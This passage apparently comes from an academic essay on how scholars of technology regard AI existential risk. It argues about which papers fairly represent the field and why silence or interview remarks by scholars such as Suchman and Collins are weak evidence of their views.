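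Dafoe's account of how competition selects technologies supports premise 4, and he published it in one of the field's own journals. The review by Bareis and colleagues is much more hostile to talk of existential risk than anything Collins has written. A fair sample of the field would have to include both papers.

Silence is also poor evidence of what a scholar believes. Suchman may think that extinction through AI is impossible, unlikely, or a subject for other people while armies are killing civilians with the systems they already have. Remarks in interviews, such as those with Richards and Hendrix, are also weaker evidence of a considered position than a paper. Collins made his comparison with the monks of Tibet in answer to a question about his book, and he might have defended it differently if the interviewer had asked him about Russell.
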